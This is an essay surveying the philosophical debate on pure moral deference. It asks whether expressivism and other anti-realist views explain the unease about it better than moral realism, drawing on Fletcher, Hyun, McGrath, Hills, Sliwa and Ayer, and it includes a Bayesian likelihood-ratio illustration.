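# Whether expressivism explains the unease about pure moral deference

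## Pure moral deference and the expressivist view of moral judgment

Moral deference means accepting a claim about right and wrong because someone else judges it true. People often accept factual claims this way, such as train times and medical diagnoses, but many find it odd to accept moral claims this way. Philosophers disagree about why, and about whether the reaction is justified. Some try to explain it with expressivism, a family of theories on which a moral sentence gets its meaning from the desire-like attitude it expresses, such as disapproval.

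Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, puts both kinds of claim into one conversation. A tourist with tickets to a boxing match runs into a friend and says he doesn't know where the stadium is. She tells him it is on 21st street. He takes her to be reliable and starts in that direction, but before they part she asks what he is going to see. When he says boxing, she tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong. He takes her to be reliable about this too, and goes back to his hotel.

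Only the second half of the story seems strange, although the tourist did the same thing in both halves. The strangeness also shows up in how people would report what they had learned. "It's on 21st street. Ruth told me" is a good answer to a question about the stadium. "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me" sounds like a joke, or like a roundabout way of saying what Ruth thinks. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) gets a similar effect from an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Howell has no qualms about depending on the map but thinks something is wrong with depending on the moral app, and the impression remains even if we assume that moral truths are objective and that some people know many of them.

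### Pure and impure deference

Relying on other people's moral opinions often bothers nobody, so Hyun (2017), in *Essays on Moral Realism*, uses three conditions to pick out the puzzling cases. A person defers purely when she judges a moral claim true on the grounds that someone else judges it true, does not think the other person is better informed about the relevant empirical facts, and has no reason to think her own judgment is impaired, for instance by drink or lack of sleep. Hyun's Vegetarian Case meets all three. Someone wonders whether eating meat is permissible and adopts another person's answer, much as one might leave one's taxes to a specialist. She does so to avoid the moral reasoning, not because she thinks the other person knows more about factory farming.

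Moral deference is impure if the adviser knows more of the facts or the person asking is in no state to judge. Such deference troubles people little, as Hyun's Nazi Case, which comes from Sarah McGrath, shows. Someone who is ignorant of the history wants to know which Nazi officials committed the worst atrocities, and she takes the word of a friend who has similar moral sensibilities and has studied the history in depth. She accepts a moral verdict from her friend, but the knowledge she lacks is historical. In the Drunk Case, a man at a bar has offended a friend with a joke, cannot think clearly about whether to apologise, and accepts the designated driver's view that he should. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, suggests that this seems harmless because he is in effect deferring to his own unimpaired self rather than treating the driver as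 a moral expert.

The Child Case works similarly. Cynthia, who is four, tries to steal her little sister's favourite toy, and believes simply on her father's word that this was wrong. Hyun classes her with the impaired because her faculties are still developing. Howell goes further, arguing that children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all. Bias counts as an impairment too. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (Davia and Palmira 2015), a teacher worries that frustration with a disruptive student will make him grade the student's paper too harshly, so he gives it the grade a colleague suggests. He knows that he should grade on merit, and distrusts only his own application of that principle.

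The boundary is less sharp than these examples make it look. Howell describes a person who asks a priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if they were good parents. The man already believes that he should not lie and should honour his father and mother, and he wants help weighing the two. The priest acts as a kind of calculator for the man's own values. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if the man does not know which values the priest used. He finds it most troubling if the man goes to the priest to acquire a new value that does not follow from anything he already holds.

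The adviser can even be one's past self. Howell imagines someone with "moral amnesia" who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. It seems problematic for him to adopt the belief on that evidence alone, whereas a man who has forgotten his wife's name should probably trust what he used to believe about it.

### Direct and indirect reliance

Hyun's conditions concern what the deferring person thinks of the adviser and of herself, whereas Fletcher applies the word "pure" to the testimony. "Stealing is wrong" is pure because it gives a moral verdict without saying why, and "capital punishment is morally wrong because it fails to deter" is impure. But a listener can rely on even pure testimony in an unremarkable way. Suppose two people both believe that if fish feel pain when caught or killed, then eating them is wrong, and one of them is an expert on which creatures feel pain. When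 the expert says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain, and can then conclude for himself that eating them is wrong because of the pain. Fletcher calls this indirect reliance, meaning that the testimony is only part of the basis for the judgment. In direct reliance, it is the whole basis.

Indirect reliance is easy to overlook, because adults have many beliefs of the form "if the facts are such and such, then it is wrong", and tend to trust advisers who share them. Fletcher finds it in an example that the philosopher Philip Nickel offered as a case of troubling deference. The speaker in Nickel's example cannot decide whether to lend rent money to a friend addicted to heroin and alcohol, and asks his mother, who says to lend it only once the friend gets his life together. Fletcher sees nothing wrong here, because the speaker can so easily take the answer as a sign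 of what his mother expects the money to do. In the extreme case, the adviser is known to be a hedonistic utilitarian, someone who judges actions only by the pleasure and pain they produce, so every moral verdict the adviser gives is also a report about net pleasure.

Hyun's conditions already exclude the fish case, since the listener thinks the speaker knows more about animal pain. They less clearly exclude someone who is fairly confident that capital punishment is wrong and counts a friend's agreement as corroboration. The relevant cases are therefore both pure and direct, and Fletcher offers two.

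In Isolated Moral Testimony, someone asks how a friend's weekend was and hears "my cousin did something immoral" before an interruption ends the conversation. He knows nothing about the cousin and too little about the friend's moral outlook to guess what happened, but he judges that the cousin did something wrong. In Change of Mind, which Fletcher borrows from McGrath, a person has carefully considered the death penalty, with all the relevant non-moral information her adviser has, and either thinks it permissible or remains undecided. She has no special reason to distrust her own judgment. She then judges the death penalty impermissible solely because the adviser says so.

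Change of Mind is the better test. In the other case, the friend clearly knows what the cousin did and the listener does not, so the deference is impure by Hyun's conditions, even though the friend states only a moral verdict. That deference is also arguably less strange, because people often hear that a stranger behaved badly and believe it. An explanation that fit the cousin case but not the death penalty case would miss most of what needs explaining.

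### The unease and the asymmetry

Fletcher distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, the unease, is that pure moral deference seems problematic. The second, the asymmetry, is that it seems more problematic than deference about ordinary factual matters. Someone could explain the unease by pointing to a feature that morality shares with other subjects, without treating morality as special.

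Both claims include the word "seems", which Fletcher chose deliberately. There may be nothing wrong with pure moral deference, in which case what needs explaining is a misleading appearance. Hyun likewise treats the unease as a psychological fact about many, but not all, people. He has met many philosophers who do not share it, and McGrath speculated in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) that it may be common only in the relatively secular, post-Enlightenment West. The evidence in this literature is largely the writers' own reactions. For example, David Enoch finds something "fishy" about moral testimony, and McGrath finds deferring "off-putting".

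The claim that pure moral deference is wrong, or at least defective, goes further than the observation that it makes people uneasy. Pessimists about moral testimony accept the claim and optimists reject it, though an optimist can feel the unease as strongly as anyone and regard it as a prejudice. Pessimists don't have to condemn every case. On Howell's account, pessimism requires only that, other things equal, a person would have done better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. Deference could still be the right choice almost every time, given the risk of acting wrongly without it.

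In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen states the asymmetry as a claim about what is prima facie problematic, meaning problematic unless something outweighs or removes the concern. If someone learns from a friend how far arctic foxes range in Kamchatka, he can believe it for twenty years on the friend's word and nobody minds. But if he believes for twenty years that hunting the foxes to extinction is wrong, and his only reason is still that the friend said so, that seems disappointing. The disappointment would vanish if he had since thought the matter over and come to believe it for his own reasons. Knutzen concludes that how people sustain a moral belief matters more than how they first acquired it. If so, one-off examples like the boxing story show only part of the phenomenon.

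The asymmetry has exceptions on both sides. Davia and Palmira point out that deferring about whether capital punishment deters crime, or whether God exists, also looks suspicious, more so than deferring about whether torturing babies is wrong. They consider whether controversy might therefore be the real source of the suspicion, and conclude that it can't be the only one. No one disputes that torturing babies is wrong, yet people would be incredulous if someone had to ask. A general tendency remains, which is all the asymmetry is meant to describe.

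### One moral sentence under several theories

Metaethics studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Metaethicists took up the unease about pure moral deference largely because McGrath argued that moral realists have more trouble explaining it than some of their opponents do. The positions are easiest to compare using a single sentence, here "Watching boxing is wrong", said by the tourist's friend, whom we'll call Ruth.

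Moral realists, as Hyun defines them, hold that Ruth has expressed a belief that represents watching boxing as having the property of wrongness. They also hold that some such beliefs are true, and that if Ruth's is true, its truth does not consist in anyone's attitudes, whether hers or her society's. Hyun illustrates this last commitment by contrasting funniness with squareness. Part of what it is for a joke to be funny is that people are disposed to laugh at it, whereas a thing's being square has nothing to do with how anyone reacts.

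Cognitivists need only accept that the judgment is a belief representing how things are, and some are not realists. An error theorist agrees that Ruth has ascribed wrongness to watching boxing, but thinks that nothing is ever wrong, so her belief is untrue. A subjectivist thinks that her belief may well be true, but that it is about attitudes, which in the simplest version are Ruth's own.

Non-cognitivists deny that Ruth has expressed a representational belief. A. J. Ayer gave the classic statement of this view in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). As a logical positivist, he held that a statement has literal meaning only if experience can bear on its truth or it is true by definition. Moral sentences seemed to meet neither condition. He therefore proposed that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and adds disapproval in the way that a tone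 of horror would. On this view, known as emotivism, Ruth has in effect said "Watching boxing!" in a disapproving voice. Ayer also thought that moral words serve to arouse feelings as well as express them, so she has been trying to influence the tourist's feelings, but has not given him a moral fact to believe.

According to van Roojen's *Expressivism* (2015), contemporary expressivists have developed emotivism rather than repudiated it. Their main addition is a systematic theory of meaning, which they need because of a problem that Peter Geach raised. "Watching boxing is wrong" can be part of a longer sentence, such as "If watching boxing is wrong, then buying your brother a ticket is wrong". Someone can say this without disapproving of boxing. Yet the words must mean the same there as when Ruth says them, or nobody could validly infer from her remark and the longer sentence that buying the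 ticket is wrong. The problem also affects advice. *Old-School Expressivism* (2022), a set of Harvard University lecture notes, makes the point that if such words changed their meaning between a question and a statement, the statement would not answer the question. Ruth could then not answer a tourist who asked whether watching boxing is wrong.

Expressivists in the modern sense therefore try to assign a state of mind to every moral sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes Allan Gibbard's attempts as the most systematic. In 1990 Gibbard proposed that the basic state is the acceptance of norms. Roughly, on this view, Ruth's remark expresses her acceptance of norms that call for people who watch boxing to feel guilty and for others to resent them. In 2003 he replaced norm-acceptance with a state of planning, akin to intending. Neither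 state is a feeling in the ordinary sense, so "desire-like attitude" covers much more than anger or guilt.

Ruth may also want to say that it is true that watching boxing is wrong, that she knows it is, or that she used to be mistaken about it. Ayer's view implies that she shouldn't talk this way. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism aims to show that an expressivist can legitimately do so. Many quasi-realists rely on minimalism about truth, on which calling a claim true says no more than the claim itself. "It is true that watching boxing is wrong" then commits Ruth to nothing beyond "Watching boxing is wrong", so an expressivist who can account for the shorter sentence needs little more to account for the longer one.

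Most contemporary expressivists are quasi-realists, as van Roojen notes. Many of them accept that there is moral knowledge and for that reason dislike the label "non-cognitivist". Their success makes their view harder to distinguish from realism, because they can no longer do so by denying that moral claims are true. If "belief" gets the same minimal treatment as "truth", it becomes hard to say what the two sides disagree about. James Dreier proposes that they disagree about the order of explanation. Realists appeal to moral properties to explain moral thought and talk, while expressivists start from moral thought and talk and use them to explain what speaking of moral properties amounts to.

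### Expressing an attitude and reporting one

Expressivists are not entitled to explain the unease by saying that a person knows his own attitudes better than anyone else does, so that asking Ruth about boxing is like asking her whether he is bored. That explanation fits subjectivism, though it is suggested by the common slogan that, for expressivists, moral judgments are "one's own attitudes".

Simple subjectivism and expressivism differ over whether a moral judgment reports an attitude or expresses it. A bored man can say "I am bored", or, as Ayer observed, he can show his boredom by his tone and gestures while talking about something else. Likewise, people can say that they dislike a performance or they can boo it. The simple subjectivist likens Ruth's remark to the report, so its truth depends on whether she disapproves of watching boxing. Expressivists liken it to the boo. Ayer offered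 a test in which one person says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another replies "You don't approve of it". If the first speaker was describing his own feelings, the reply contradicts him. Ayer held that it does not, because the first speaker made no statement about his feelings.

Expressivists also don't have to say that Ruth's disapproval makes her remark true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel with "Grass is green", which is the appropriate thing to say for someone who believes that grass is green, though the belief doesn't make it true. Expressivists can likewise say that disapproving of something makes it appropriate to call it "wrong" without making it wrong. Whether Ruth is mistaken about boxing is then a further moral question, which examining her state of mind will not answer.

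When the tourist wonders whether watching boxing is wrong, the simple subjectivist takes him to be wondering whether he disapproves of it, and he is normally the best authority on that. The expressivist takes him to be thinking about boxing and undecided about what attitude to take towards it, so even perfect knowledge of his existing attitudes would not settle the question. To defer to Ruth, he would have to come to disapprove of watching boxing because she says it is wrong. Fletcher's own explanation of the unease starts from how hard that is.

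## The argument that the unease counts in favour of non-cognitivism

If non-cognitivists can explain the unease about pure moral deference and moral realists cannot, then the unease is evidence against realism. McGrath developed this argument in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011), but she was not trying to refute realism. She told Pierson and Gibert, in the *Sarah McGrath* episode of their bioethics podcast, that she came to the subject believing that moral questions have objectively correct answers. In the 2011 paper she mainly wanted to show how formidable the puzzle is, and she also identified the reply she found most promising.

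### Why realism seems to make deference ordinary

People who have studied meteorology predict the weather more reliably than the rest of us, so it makes sense to take their word for it. Even deference about plain facts looks odd when nobody has such an advantage. McGrath imagines two people looking out of the same window. It would be strange for one to ask the other what the weather was like and simply accept the answer. It would also be strange for a mathematician to defer to a colleague he considers no better at mathematics than himself.

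Suppose that moral realism is true. In a passage that Fletcher quotes, McGrath observes that moral facts, as realists understand them, are in general "neither trivial nor completely unknowable". Since these facts can be known but aren't obvious to everyone, we would expect some people to know more of them than others do. Realists also can't hold, as simple subjectivists can, that each person is the best judge of her own moral claims. So some people should be moral experts, at least relative to others, and deferring to them should seem as ordinary as trusting a weather forecast.

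Believing a counterintuitive claim on an expert's word seems strange when the claim is moral, but not when it is about physics. McGrath recalls a lecture on time travel at MIT in which the physicist's claims went against her ordinary sense of how things are. If a physicist says that there is really no such thing as "up", the audience will usually believe it. She then imagines a student who sleeps through the argument in a lecture by the philosopher Peter Singer and wakes up to hear that people owe as much to distant strangers as to those close to them. The student writes this down and believes it because he learned it in class.

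Some anti-realists explain the unease by comparing moral judgments to cheers. Nobody defers to others about whether to cheer for the Yankees, because everyone knows that cheering isn't a matter of getting something right. If moral judgments are like cheers, nobody can make them more reliably than anyone else, so there is nothing to gain from asking an expert.

### The argument in five steps

Davia and Palmira state the puzzle as a short deductive argument. If realism is true, there are moral experts; if there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious; but moral deference does seem suspicious, so realism is false. This conclusion is too strong, because something can seem suspicious without being so. McGrath herself claimed only that the unease casts "at least some prima facie doubt" on the realist's picture. Hyun reconstructs the argument in a way that fits her more modest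 claim:

1. Pure moral deference seems problematic to many people.
2. Certain anti-realist theories explain this well.
3. Moral realism does not explain it well.
4. If one of two competing theories about a subject gives a good explanation of a significant fact within that subject, and the other doesn't, the fact counts significantly in favour of the first theory.
5. So the unease counts significantly in favour of those anti-realist theories and against realism.

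This argument is an inference to the best explanation, meaning that it supports a theory on the grounds that the theory explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Hyun calls the argument the Rebutting Puzzle and regards premises 2 and 3 as the contentious ones.

Premise 2 refers to "certain" anti-realist theories, and non-cognitivism is only one of them. McGrath also considered subjectivism and constructivism, the view that the outcome of some specified process of deliberation determines moral truths. Even if the argument succeeded, non-cognitivists would still have to show that their explanation was better than other anti-realists' explanations.

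According to Hyun, premise 2 is initially plausible because on some anti-realist views people hardly differ in how reliable their moral judgments are. For an emotivist like Ayer, there is no moral truth to be reliable about. Quasi-realists can't say this so easily, because they want to speak of moral truth, knowledge and error. Once they allow that people can be mistaken about morality, they seem to allow that some people are mistaken less often. The argument therefore supports Ayer's view more clearly than it supports the expressivism that most non-cognitivists now hold.

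Davia and Palmira make a related point about constructivists. Christine Korsgaard holds that anyone who acts is committed to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. On her view, moral truths depend on what agents are committed to, but they are the same for everybody. McGrath had thought that this view escaped the puzzle. Davia and Palmira disagree, because deference normally seems fine on questions that have the same answer for everybody. McGrath has come to a similar opinion, and told Pierson and Gibert that if a constructivist procedure has a correct result, some people will be better at carrying it out, just as some are better at mathematics. The puzzle therefore arises for any theory on which the answer to a moral question doesn't depend on whom you ask, including forms of expressivism that try to preserve the objectivity of morality.

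### Removing a reason for realism

Hyun thinks philosophers have overlooked a second way of using the unease against realism. David Brink argued that only realism naturally explains how people conduct moral inquiry. People make moral claims in the form of assertions and appear to refer to moral properties. They argue as though there were right answers, deliberate when they are unsure, and think they could be mistaken. Brink concluded that anti-realists have to overcome a presumption in favour of realism.

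But people's reluctance to defer to others on moral questions is also part of how they conduct moral inquiry. If realists can't explain this reluctance, realism fits ordinary practice less well than Brink supposed. Hyun calls this the Undercutting Puzzle. The puzzle does not require premise 2, so an anti-realist with no explanation of the unease could still use it.

The conclusion is correspondingly weaker, since it undermines one argument for realism without supporting any particular rival, and the features Brink listed still need explaining. Hyun allows that the unease might not weaken Brink's argument much by itself. He suggests that an anti-realist could combine it with other awkward facts, such as people's resistance to treating moral beliefs as evidence against scientific claims, and many people's inclination to say that in ethics "it's all relative". Realists who want to answer both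 puzzles have to explain the unease themselves, because refuting the anti-realists' explanations would leave the second puzzle unsolved.

### Hills's challenge to cognitivism

Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, raises a similar problem for the view that moral judgments are beliefs. Suppose someone tells you how many millions a one per cent increase in sales tax would raise. You might check whether she knows about tax and has thought carefully about the matter. If so, you should believe her. Now suppose she says that increasing sales tax is morally wrong. Many people think you should ask her why and judge her reasons for yourself, rather than simply check her moral credentials and agree.

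Hills finds plausible three claims that are hard to reconcile. The first is that moral judgments are beliefs. The second is that beliefs should respond to evidence, including the testimony of reliable people. The third is that moral judgments should not, other things equal, respond to pure moral testimony.

She considers several explanations of the third claim that would remove the tension, and finds a problem with each. One is that there is no good evidence for any moral judgment. But then people should also ignore moral arguments and thought experiments, and nobody objects to relying on those. Another is that other people's moral judgments are unreliable. Many are, but if you knew that someone's judgment was better than yours, trusting her would seem the most responsible course. A third is that your other evidence always outweighs what you are told. That may be so for the wrongness of torturing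 innocent children, but many moral questions have no obvious answer.

Hills concludes that a person who declines to take a moral claim on trust often does so because she thinks she ought to settle the question for herself, and isn't thinking about reliability at all. On this view, testimony is what philosophers call the right kind of reason for a belief but the wrong kind of reason for a moral judgment. An offer of money is likewise the wrong kind of reason for a belief, since it may make you want to believe something but has no bearing on whether it is true. If testimony is the right kind of reason for beliefs but not for moral judgments, the two appear to be different states. Non-cognitivists can accept this, because they never thought that moral judgments were ordinary beliefs.

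Hills offers cognitivists a reply to this argument, though she defends neither cognitivism nor non-cognitivism. She distinguishes a broad sense of "belief", which covers states that represent the world and typically respond to evidence, from a narrow sense, which covers only those that aim at knowledge. Narrow beliefs should respond to testimony, because testimony can provide knowledge. But there may also be broad beliefs, which Hills calls "uliefs", that aim at moral understanding. One exercises this understanding by judging that something is wrong because one grasps the reasons why it is. Someone forming a ulief that a sales tax is unjust would rely on the fact that it takes a larger share from the poor, not on the bare statement that it is unjust, which is not one of the reasons why it is. Her ulief could still be true or false, and she could use it in an argument like any other belief.

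Hills acknowledges a difficulty with the proposal. It requires two kinds of belief-like state, and she thinks a person could hold one kind of belief that something is so while holding the other kind that it isn't. Still, if the proposal is even coherent, a state can resist testimony without being desire-like, so the step from the unease to non-cognitivism needs more support.

### The comparison in numbers

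How strongly the unease favours non-cognitivism over realism depends on how much more likely it would be if non-cognitivism were true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, expresses this in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(unease | non-cognitivism) / P(unease | realism)

The prior odds are the ratio of the probability of non-cognitivism to that of realism before we consider the unease, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. P(unease | realism) is the probability that people would feel the unease if realism were true.

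The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone considers realism twice as probable as non-cognitivism, so her prior odds for non-cognitivism are 1:2. She thinks the unease would have a probability of 0.6 if non-cognitivism were true and 0.2 if realism were. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which raises her odds to 3:2. If she thinks these are the only two possible theories, her probability for non-cognitivism rises from about 33% to 60%.

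To show that the unease favours neither theory, a critic must bring the ratio to 1. The table shows several ways to do this, and one case in which the evidence favours realism instead.

| What the critic shows | P(unease given non-cognitivism) | P(unease given realism) | Ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the argument stands | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3:2 |
| The non-cognitivist explanation fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1:2 |
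| Realists have an equally good explanation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1:2 |
| The first explanation is weaker than it looked, and realists have a partial one | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1:2 |
| The non-cognitivist explanation fails, and realists have a good one | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1:6 |

A ratio of 1 returns the odds to where they were before, without refuting non-cognitivism. The choice between the theories must then rest on other arguments.

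McGrath now thinks that the unease gives anti-realists no advantage. She told Pierson and Gibert that deference would have to seem odd because of how people see morality, whichever theory of it is true. Suppose that the unease has a probability of 0.6 among people who treat morality like cheering for a team and 0.2 among people who treat moral questions as having correct answers, and that nothing else affects it. Most people belong to the second group, since they argue about abortion and try to change the law on it, which they wouldn't do about a matter of taste. Both theories must be tested against people as they are, so the unease has a probability of 0.2 on either theory and the likelihood ratio is 1. McGrath adds that sophisticated anti-realists work hard to explain why morality seems objective, and in doing so lose whatever made the unease easy for them to explain.

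A non-cognitivist can reply that the nature of moral judgment affects the unease. If a moral judgment is a feeling that people cannot easily acquire on someone's word, then a person who tries to defer may have this difficulty whatever she believes about morality. Fletcher gives an explanation of this kind, and a quasi-realist can use it because it doesn't assume that there is no moral truth. But Fletcher also regards it as compatible with realism. If realists can adopt it too, it raises the probability of the unease on both views and may leave the ratio of the two probabilities near 1.

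Howell's reaction to his imaginary moral app bears on how probable the unease is if realism is true. He remains uneasy even when he assumes that there are objective moral truths, which is surprising if the unease is a response to their absence. However, his report is weak evidence, because someone who assumes realism only for a thought experiment may keep reacting out of habit.

### Where the objections apply

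Premise 1 is only that many people feel uneasy, and experiments can test how many do. Optimists about moral testimony can accept it. Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that relying on moral testimony is no more problematic than relying on other testimony. McShane (2019) argues in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony* that the two kinds of testimony do not differ in principle in how they pass on support for a belief. These conclusions threaten Hills's challenge more directly than they threaten Hyun's reconstruction, because Hills starts from a claim about how people should form moral judgments, whereas Hyun starts from how deference seems to people.

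Another objection is that a theory of moral judgment doesn't have to explain the unease at all. Joshua Blanchard, in *Moral Realism and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2018), argues that "inappropriate" is ambiguous, and that realism implies only that moral deference is an appropriate way to form beliefs. If people are uneasy because they see a moral fault in deference, realists can agree with them. In Hyun's reconstruction, this objection is best directed at the use of premise 4, which applies only to facts that the competing theories ought to explain.

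Realists who offer their own explanation of the unease dispute premise 3. McGrath points out that it is hard to tell who the moral experts are, Davia and Palmira compare moral deference to deferring to an equal, and Hyun argues that moral deference is unfair and bad for society. Any of these explanations would make the unease more probable given realism.

Premise 2 faces two objections. Hyun argues that the anti-realist explanations apply to too many cases, because they imply that deference by children and drunk people should seem just as problematic as pure moral deference. Other critics argue that if non-cognitivism makes deference pointless or nearly impossible, it can't explain why deferring is sometimes sensible. Both objections are strongest against the simplest explanation, that deference seems odd because there is no moral truth to pass on.

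## Explanations from the absence of moral truth or knowledge

The simplest anti-realist explanation of the unease is that moral deference is pointless, because nobody has any moral truths to pass on. Hyun calls this the No-Truth Account. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People defer in order to get true judgments. They listen to a weather forecaster, for instance, because they want a judgment about tomorrow's weather that is likely to be true.
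2. So pure moral deference has a point only if it is a way of getting true moral judgments.
3. Moral judgments cannot be true.
4. So pure moral deference never has a point, and people feel uneasy about it because they recognise this, perhaps only implicitly.

Step 3 comes from emotivism. Ayer thought that if one person says stealing is wrong and another says it isn't, it makes no sense to ask which of them is right. He compared moral sentences to commands and cries of pain, which nobody can verify because they don't state anything.

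An error theorist can give nearly the same explanation. She thinks that moral judgments are beliefs but that none of them is true, so she too can say that deference never produces a true one. So even if the No-Truth Account succeeded, it would not show that moral judgments are desire-like.

### If there is no moral knowledge

A similar explanation appeals to the absence of moral knowledge instead of moral truth. Robert Hopkins, whose distinction Fletcher borrows, separates two kinds of pessimist about moral testimony. Some think that it doesn't make moral knowledge available, while others think that it may, but that using the knowledge is unacceptable. The most sweeping reason for the first view is that there is no moral knowledge. If that's right, and people trust testimony in order to gain knowledge, they have no reason to trust it about morality.

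In a survey also called *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives two reasons for rejecting this explanation. One is that testimony can be useful without passing on knowledge, because it may still give the listener a true or better justified belief. A sceptic would therefore have to deny moral truth and moral justification, as well as moral knowledge, to show that there is no reason to trust moral testimony.

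Her other reason is that someone who denied all three should stop making moral judgments altogether. People who refuse to take Ruth's word about boxing don't usually stop. They want to make up their own minds, even though the sceptic's reasons for distrusting Ruth are equally reasons for them to distrust themselves.

An emotivist can resist part of this. If disapproval was never meant to be true, nobody has to give it up on learning that it can't be. But the emotivist has trouble explaining why making up one's own mind seems to matter. If there is nothing to get right, disapproval the tourist picks up from Ruth in a moment seems no worse than disapproval he reaches after a week of thought.

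A more modest proposal is that moral knowledge exists but is know-how, like knowing how to swim, which is hard to learn by being told. Hills finds this plausible for some of what good people know, such as how to be kind without being patronising. But she also knows *that* she should be kind and not patronising, and sees no reason why others couldn't learn that from testimony. What Ruth tells the tourist about boxing is of this second kind.

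Fletcher mentions that Bernard Williams can be read as arguing in the opposite direction. If there were ethical knowledge, there would be ethical experts to whom people could simply defer. Williams found that idea absurd, so there is no ethical knowledge. The argument assumes that simply deferring to those who have knowledge is appropriate. Howell would reject that assumption, since he accepts that moral testimony can provide knowledge but thinks that relying on it can still reflect badly on a person's character.

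### Impure deference would be pointless too

Hyun's main objection to the No-Truth Account is that it covers too many cases. If moral judgments can't be true, the drunk man gains no truth by accepting that he should apologise, and neither does four-year-old Cynthia when her father tells her that stealing the toy was wrong. Nor does someone who asks a well-read friend which Nazi officials committed the worst atrocities. On this account, all three should seem to be wasting their time, yet hardly anyone finds their deference odd. The objection applies equally to the account based on knowledge.

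Ayer's theory suggests a reply in the Nazi Case. Ayer held that apparent disputes about values are really disputes about facts. We try to show an opponent that he is mistaken about someone's motive or the effects of an action, and we expect him to share our attitude once he agrees about the facts, because he has usually had much the same moral education. Likewise, if two friends have similar moral sensibilities, one friend's condemnation of an official is good evidence about what the official did. The person who defers can therefore learn a historical truth, even though on Ayer's view there is no moral truth to learn.

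The drunk man may also be trying to learn a truth about how he will feel about the joke when he is sober. Cynthia's case is harder for the emotivist to explain, because she isn't working out how her sister's toy bears on her future feelings, and her father knows nothing relevant about the theft that she doesn't. An emotivist could say that her father is shaping her attitudes, since Ayer thought that moral words serve to arouse feelings and stimulate action. Her deference would then have a point other than acquiring a truth, so step 1 would be false. Adults might also have reasons to adopt other people's attitudes, such as getting along with their neighbours, so it would no longer follow that their deference is pointless.

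So the objection is less damaging than it first appears where the adviser has more information, but it succeeds in the case of children.

### Whether people have to believe the theory

The No-Truth Account also requires people to recognise that moral deference is pointless, but most people are not emotivists. Hyun turns this into a dilemma for anyone who uses the unease as evidence against realism. On the first horn, everyone who feels uneasy believes some anti-realist theory on which moral deference is defective. Realists can then explain the unease, because a false belief can cause unease as easily as a true one. A driver who thinks her car is rigged to explode will be nervous about starting it, whether or not there is a bomb.

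Some of the people who feel uneasy may not believe any such theory. They may be realists, or have no view about what morality is. The No-Truth Account wouldn't explain their unease, since they don't recognise the flaw that is supposed to cause it. This possibility is more realistic, since Howell remains uneasy even when he assumes that there are objective moral truths.

Anti-realists could drop the requirement that people recognize the pointlessness of moral deference, and say that the pointlessness causes the unease directly. Hyun finds this implausible. If the milk in his refrigerator has gone sour, but he hasn't looked at it or tasted it for days, its sourness probably doesn't explain why he is reluctant to drink it.

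The comparison with milk may be too hasty. Native speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and some hold mistaken theories about their own grammar. Perhaps competent users of moral language likewise have a tacit sense that it isn't for stating facts, whatever they believe when they do philosophy. But it would be strange if this tacit emotivism affected how they treat testimony and almost nothing else. People argue about moral questions as though there were right answers, and worry that they may have got them wrong.

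### Moral truth in a minimal sense

Most contemporary expressivists could not use the No-Truth Account even if it worked, because they are quasi-realists and reject step 3. They often do so by appealing to minimalism about truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* describes a related view on which calling a claim true expresses agreement with it. Some philosophers treat claims about knowledge similarly. An expressivist who follows them can say that Ruth knows that watching boxing is wrong, and so can't appeal to an absence of moral knowledge either.

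Expressivists can't explain the unease just by saying that moral judgments are true only in this minimal sense and that deference aims at something more substantial. On the deflationary views that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, no substantial property separates true sentences from false ones. If that holds for all sentences, weather forecasts lack the property too, so morality is no different in this respect. An expressivist who thinks that forecasts are true in a more substantial sense still has to show why the difference matters to someone deciding whom to trust. The tourist wants to think that watching boxing is wrong only if it is wrong. He can have that aim, and think that Ruth would help him achieve it, without any theory of truth.

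Deference also seems fine on some subjects where few people believe in mind-independent facts, such as fashion and etiquette. In one of Hyun's examples, a man dressing for a dinner party asks his wife whether a brown jacket would be unfashionable. She knows nothing about the jacket that he doesn't, but he takes her word for it to avoid thinking about it himself. In another, someone accepts a friend's view that it would be impolite to use the recipient's first name in a work email. Hyun directs these examples at constructivists, but they also count against the view that deference seems odd wherever there are no mind-independent facts.

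An emotivist could answer that fashion and etiquette do involve ordinary facts, about what people wear and what offends them. Sliwa's example of Anna is harder to treat this way. Anna wants to be polite but can't always tell when an email sounds rude, so she relies on a friend who is better at judging this. Sliwa points out that whether an email is rude depends on whether the recipient would be *reasonably* offended, and a survey of people's reactions would not settle that. Yet Anna's reliance on her friend seems sensible.

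Like McGrath, Sliwa thinks that non-cognitivists face a trade-off, which she traces to moral disagreement. Emotivists can easily explain why moral testimony is troubling, but their view is implausible because it can't account for moral disagreement. Ayer accepted that "Thrift is a virtue" and "Thrift is a vice" don't contradict each other. He thought that people who agree about all the facts and still differ run out of arguments and resort to "mere abuse". More sophisticated non-cognitivists can account for disagreement, but they lose the easy explanation as a result. Sliwa quotes Gibbard as saying that, in the right conditions, the fact that someone else finds a norm credible must count in favour of accepting it oneself. On that view, some moral deference is perfectly reasonable.

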